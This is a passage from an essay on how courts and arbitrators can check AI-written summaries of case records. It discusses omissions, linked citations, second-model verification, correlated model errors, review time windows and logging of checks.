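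The three kinds of error leave different amounts of evidence. False citations can be enough to prove that nobody checked them, as the Quebec case shows. If a judgment states that the witness identified Mr Doyle, his lawyer can use the witness statement to show that the finding is wrong, without mentioning AI. But if the judgment never mentions the quarrel over money, she has almost no evidence of an error.

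Parties have a better chance if they act before the decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers advise them to ask arbitrators at the start which tool they will use, for what, and how they will verify its output. They also suggest using a procedural order to limit AI use. If an arbitrator then denies using AI and the award suggests otherwise, the party can use the contradiction as evidence. A party in court has less leverage because she doesn't choose the judge or agree the terms of his work.

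### Is an ordinary appeal enough?

Some lawyers would say that none of this matters, because appeals already correct bad decisions whatever caused them. A party needs to show that the finding is wrong or the reasons are inadequate, whether the judge misread the transcript, trusted a careless clerk or relied on an AI summary. *Medpro* shows that the existing rules can deal with borrowed text. An inquiry into how judges prepare would be intrusive and slow, and would encourage losing parties to allege AI use in every case. There is also no obvious reason to treat a software mistake more severely than the same mistake by a tired judge.

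This argument is convincing for fabrications, and for distortions that appear in the judgment. The parties have the record and a strong reason to compare it with what the judge wrote, so a separate right to challenge AI use would add little in those cases.

It is much less convincing for omissions. Appeals from the First-tier Tribunal are limited to points of law, so a party who thinks the judge overlooked a fact has to present this as a legal error, such as inadequate reasons. Appeal judges are also supposed to read decisions benevolently. If the reasons are unclear, they look at the evidence and arguments, and they dismiss the appeal if these make it apparent why the judge decided as he did and the reason is valid. The Upper Tribunal admitted in *Medpro* that the line between finding a judge's reasons and supplying new ones is extremely fine. An appeal court could therefore credit a judge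 with considering something that his summary left out.

Arbitration offers even less protection, because in many places the parties cannot appeal. Quebec's courts can annul an award only on a short list of grounds, and a party has three months to apply. Osman and its association filed two or three days before the deadline, even though anyone could look up the false citations in their case.

Appeals also come late and are expensive. Osman won the annulment but received no money from it. Nine months after the first hearing, both sides had to choose another arbitrator and argue again about whether the notice was late.

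## Can checking be made quicker without becoming a formality?

Appeals rarely reveal omissions, so courts have to rely on the check to find them. Courts can make checking quicker by changing the software, the order in which the judge reads, the tasks they give to AI or the person who checks. Most of these changes help with fabrications and distortions, but few help much with omissions. Some of the fastest methods also lead people to accept more errors.

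### Links to the source

Checking is quicker when each pinpoint citation links to the right page, because the checker doesn't have to search for it. Legal experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) asked for features like this, including clause summaries with direct links. If each search takes three minutes, links for 100 statements would save five hours. Links only speed up citation checks, so they help the checker find fabrications and distortions but not omissions.

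*Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) reports early tests at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, where editors correct AI summaries of the allegations in new lawsuits. The two editors mentioned earlier tried two kinds of highlighting. Attention highlighting was the word-by-word shading that cut their median time per case from 148 seconds to 83. Source highlighting marked only the sentences whose wording best matched the summary. Each test used 22 cases, and for each case one editor worked with highlights and the other without.

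Source highlighting made little difference to checking time (118 seconds against 120), which is discouraging because highlighting is closer to today's citation links. The editors didn't trust a single marked passage, so they checked the rest of the case as well. One asked, "So do I just trust that one section that was highlighted?" The doubt was sensible, because a passage elsewhere may qualify the marked one. But these cases averaged only about 15 pages, and links should save more time in a 500-page transcript.

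Attention highlighting also helped the editors fix some omissions, because the paler shading sometimes marked details that were missing from the summary. However, one editor felt confident that a case involved no injuries because any would have been shaded. The model scored only the first 4,800 words or so of each case and the software left the rest unshaded, so an injury described later would not have been highlighted. Nobody scored the edited summaries, so the editors may have saved some of the time by missing errors.

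A later experiment suggests that highlighting key facts can make checking quicker but errors easier to miss. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether a language model had answered a maths or reading question correctly. When the model highlighted the key facts, their average time fell from 62 seconds to 47. They became slightly better at recognising correct answers, but caught 55 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 72 per cent without highlights. The questions were much shorter than a transcript, but highlights could also make a bad summary look well supported.

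Links also help only if people open them. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about food science, warns, "Evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny." In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64 per cent of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Checking was their whole task, though, and a judge with 100 citations and a hearing in an hour has more reason to skip some.

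Arranging the documents differently may do more to reveal omissions. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people summaries of sets of 60 news articles, with ten questions about each summary and its sources. Everyone had the same links, but people who saw the articles in a plain list scored 6.3 on average and took just over 12 minutes. When the software arranged the articles around the parts of the summary they related to, people scored 8.6 and took about eight minutes.

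Another layout grouped the articles by subject and placed the summary's sentences among them. Checking with this layout was as accurate as with the list, but not clearly faster. In a demonstration, it showed that the summary had largely left out a group of 26 science articles. A judge with a thousand exhibits could use such a layout to notice that a summary omitted all the site inspection reports, but it would not reveal that the summary left out one sentence of a witness statement.

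### Breaking a transcript into small facts

To find a missing sentence without re-reading everything, a checker needs a list of what the transcript contains. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype that makes one for depositions:

1. A language model writes out the key facts in the transcript as short, self-contained sentences, called nuggets. Each nugget comes with the page and line numbers of the testimony that supports it.
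2. A model compares the nuggets with the summary. It scores each one 2 if the summary includes it fully, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all, and explains which part is absent.
3. A model also rates the summary's citations for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. It rated the citation for the $10 million life insurance policy, mentioned earlier, accurate but insufficient.

The nuggets for the warehouse statement should include "The witness had fallen out with Mr Doyle over money (line 6)". That nugget would score 0, so the checker would see the omission without opening the statement.

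The prototype supports two tasks. The first is choosing between two summaries, such as a short one and a fuller one. The screen shows them side by side, marks shared facts in green and facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow, and lists facts missing from both. The second is correcting a single summary. The user sees the transcript, the summary and suggestions together, decides which facts to add or fix, and makes every edit herself.

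This could save a lot of time. A deposition of 3,760 lines fills about 150 pages at 25 lines a page, so re-reading it takes three hours at the pace assumed earlier. If the software listed 300 missing facts and the checker spent five seconds on each, the check would take 25 minutes. But these figures are guesses. Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine transcripts and report no tests with users, so nobody knows whether it saves time or how many errors people would find with it.

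Its main weakness is that a language model writes the list. If the model leaves out the quarrel over money, the screen will not show it as missing. If the model shortens "I took him to be Mr Doyle" to "the man was Mr Doyle", the nugget will match a summary with the same distortion. The checker could test the list by reading ten random pages of the transcript and checking that the list includes their main facts, which would take about 12 minutes. She should do this before relying on the list because, as the car-fault experiment showed, people who see an incomplete list tend to underestimate what is missing.

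A fixed checklist avoids part of the problem because people decide in advance what a summary needs to cover. *Gavel* (2026), a test of AI summaries of legal cases, uses a checklist with 26 items. For late appeals, a court's list might include the length of the delay, the reason for it and any evidence of illness. A judge can notice an empty entry in seconds but still has to look in the file to see whether the evidence exists. The checklist does not help when a summary omits a fact that nobody thought to list.

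### Reading before the summary

A judge can limit anchoring by reading the record before the summary, so that her first impression comes from the witnesses and she has something to compare the summary with. She can then use the summary as an index while she writes. Reading in this order can help her notice every kind of error, but it saves much less time. Finding 40 passages again more quickly saves about two hours, as in the earlier example, while skipping a 500-page transcript would save more than eight.

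Even people who have read the record can disagree about omissions. Epps, Njoo and colleagues, in *Adapting Abstractive Summarization to Court Examinations in a Zero-Shot Setting*, asked two people to read each witness examination in full and then rate AI summaries of it. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.69 on whether summaries of the unaltered transcripts were factual, but only 0.31 on whether they were complete. The summaries came from an older model, but it is still difficult to decide what is important. A judge who has listed the disputed issues is better placed to decide.

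The judge could also write her own draft and then ask the tool what she left out. This keeps the tool's account from influencing her reasoning and can catch her omissions. If the tool suggests ten passages with page numbers, she can check them in about 15 minutes. That check adds to her work and the method saves no drafting time, so the reason to use it is accuracy. If the tool finds nothing missing, that is only weak evidence that her draft is complete, because models often miss omissions.

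Researchers call this kind of sequence cognitive forcing. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), the user has to make her own prediction before she sees the machine's. A judge who is short of time could do a smaller version by reading the parties' submissions, spending ten minutes listing the evidence she expects to matter, and only then opening the summary. She would notice if the summary left out a point she expected, but might not notice if it left out a surprising answer from cross-examination.

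### Which tasks to choose

Paper-based procedural decisions, like the one in *VP Evans*, are the easiest place to start. A checker can re-read a 40-page application in full in about 50 minutes, which covers every kind of error. The time saved per case is also small, so a court needs many such cases to save much time overall.

Cases that depend on a witness's credibility are the least suitable for quicker checking, because a small distortion in a summary can make a truthful witness appear to contradict herself. The judge needs the exact words, and sometimes the recording, so a summary can help locate testimony but can't safely replace it.

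The label "procedural" is not a reliable guide, however. The application in *Medpro* was only for permission to appeal late, but it depended partly on how much weight the judge gave the director's illness. A court should therefore look at what the parties disagree about. If they disagree about whether someone is telling the truth, the judge should read the evidence in full, even when the hearing is short or there is no hearing.

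Within a case, extracting single facts is safer than condensing an argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. Some had the full article, some had three relevant passages and others had an AI-written explanation. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and short summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the explanation. A court could therefore use quick citation checks for dates and amounts, and re-read the full source for summaries of contested evidence.

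### Who should check

Having a clerk check the summary saves the judge time, but the court saves none if the clerk takes as long as the judge would. A clerk may also overlook an omission because she doesn't know which issues the judge thinks are important. If the judge writes those issues down first, the clerk can check that the summary covers them, as well as looking for faulty citations. For findings of fact, the judge should still read the disputed testimony herself, because she has to decide what it proves.

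The parties can check a summary of their own submissions quickly, as in the American Arbitration Association's procedure, though at their own expense. This works best when both have lawyers and can see the record.

Checking is fastest when a second language model does it. *RefVerifier* (2026), a program that checks claims in scientific papers against the works they cite, took a median of 11 minutes per paper. A typical paper had about 60 claims, which would take a person an hour and a half at 90 seconds each. But in a test, the program chose the right one of four verdicts for only 71 per cent of claims. Its developers used small models to save money, so stronger models might do better.

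False alarms reduce the time saved, but a person can often dismiss them quickly. Suppose two of a summary's 100 statements are wrong, and the second model flags both along with ten correct ones. The checker can look up those 12 in 18 minutes, instead of spending two and a half hours on all 100. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of automated citation checkers, concludes that they are worthwhile only in narrow circumstances, such as when errors are common or a person filters out the false alarms.

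Errors that both models miss are a bigger problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

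Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the researchers' measure, the three models gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Adding five weaker models to a group of six leading ones made the errors less alike and raised the accuracy of the majority's answer from 90 to 91.5 per cent, but the original three still did better on the same questions, at 93.3 per cent. A different kind of software may not solve this either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors with another type of automated judge.

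None of these researchers tested summaries of testimony, so the rates could be different in court. But two models could easily make the same mistake about Mr Doyle and present "I took him to be" as a firm identification, and their matching results would give the checker false confidence. A court can use a second model to find errors, but a person should still check the summary even if the second model finds none.

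The form of the second model's output also affects how quickly and accurately people check. Irons and colleagues found that people took 46 seconds per answer with the full article, 33 with the three passages and 25 with the AI explanation. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, yet people who read the explanation accepted 86.5 per cent of all answers. Their average scores imply that they caught only about 40 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with about 74 per cent for people with the full article and about 81 per cent for those with the passages.

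The comparison puts AI explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer and had told participants that a different AI was checking it. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped more. Still, it seems safer to ask a second model for passages that support or contradict each statement and let the checker decide. This takes a little longer than reading a verdict, but it lets the checker see the evidence.

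### How long the window should be

A court can work out how long a check will take from the length of the record, the number of cited statements and the consequences of a mistake. Using the speeds assumed earlier, a simple formula is:

hours needed = p/50 + n/40 + b

Here p is the number of pages the checker reads in full, at 50 an hour, and n is the number of cited statements that rely on other pages, which she looks up at 40 an hour, or 90 seconds each. The time for corrections is b. The value of p depends on the stakes, so it may be zero for a scheduling conference but should cover the whole record for findings of fact.

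In a hypothetical case, a judge receives a summary of a 300-page transcript, with 80 cited statements. She has two hours a day for checking and allows half an hour for corrections.

| What the summary is for | Pages read in full | Citations looked up separately | Hours needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling conference | 0 | 80 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Temporary order | 100 on the disputed issues | 50 | 3.75 | 2 |
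| Findings of fact | 300 | 0 | 6.5 | 4 |

A flat 48-hour limit would be simpler, but the judge's working time would depend on when it started. If it started at 9 am on Monday, she would have four free hours before it ended on Wednesday morning. That is enough for the first two uses. For findings of fact, she would be two and a half hours short and would have read at most 200 of the 300 pages. If the limit started at 4 pm on Friday, it would end on Sunday, and she would have almost no working time for any of the uses.

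The flat limit is easy to enforce, and nobody has to argue about the stakes. A court could keep it for short records, counted in working days, and use the formula for records above a certain length. The formula depends on reading speeds, which each court should measure for itself. Lay participants in the study by Irons and colleagues took 33 seconds per answer with the relevant passages in front of them, so 90 seconds per citation leaves some time to read the surrounding text, though legal testimony may need more.

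If the final deadline is fixed, the summary has to arrive early enough to leave time for the check. A judge who must issue a decision on Friday needs the summary for her findings by the previous Friday, or earlier if she also has to write the decision. If the court can't give her that time, it should limit the summary's use to finding passages. Otherwise she would be responsible for a check she had no time to do.

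Allowing more time for checking doesn't make it quicker. It gives the checker a chance to find omissions, but she may not use the extra time, or may spend six hours polishing the summary's wording. The court needs other evidence that she compared the summary with the record.

### What to record

A useful log would identify the summary, the source record and the checker, and give the date of the check and how long it took. It would also show which parts of the record the checker read in full, which citations she looked up and what she corrected. An entry might read: "Read pages 1–120 and all cross-examination. Looked up 35 other citations. Corrected one date and added the witness's quarrel with the defendant." This is more informative than "verified", and it shows which pages the checker did not read in full.

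Logs can help an appeal court see whether anyone read the relevant pages, although they can't directly reveal an omission. A court can also use them to see which errors its checkers find and how long they take, and so improve its windows. Parties could use logs too, since knowing which pages the checker skipped would give them something specific to raise. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) connects rights to an explanation of AI used in court with people's ability to contest it.

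At three minutes per entry, a court that produces 5,000 summaries a year would spend 250 hours on logging. Software can do part of the work, as in the Thomson Reuters test, where a timer started when the summary appeared and stopped when the editor submitted it. But automatic records are easy to misread. A page may be open without anyone reading it, and a judge who reads on paper will appear to have done nothing. If courts judge their staff by these records, some people will leave documents open to look thorough.

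The stronger objection is that a detailed log exposes how a judge thinks. If it shows that she returned to one email four times, the losing party may argue that she gave it too much weight, and other judges may then hesitate to reread documents. The English guidance avoids this problem because it does not generally require judges to describe how they prepared.

A court could reduce this risk by keeping two records. The parties would see a short statement of what AI summarised, who checked it and whether that person read the whole case record. The judge's corrections and notes would stay private, and the court would use only anonymous totals from them to measure errors. The statement would not show which evidence the judge found convincing. It also couldn't prove that she read attentively, but she would have to sign a specific claim about what she read, which is harder to do after a two-minute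 look.
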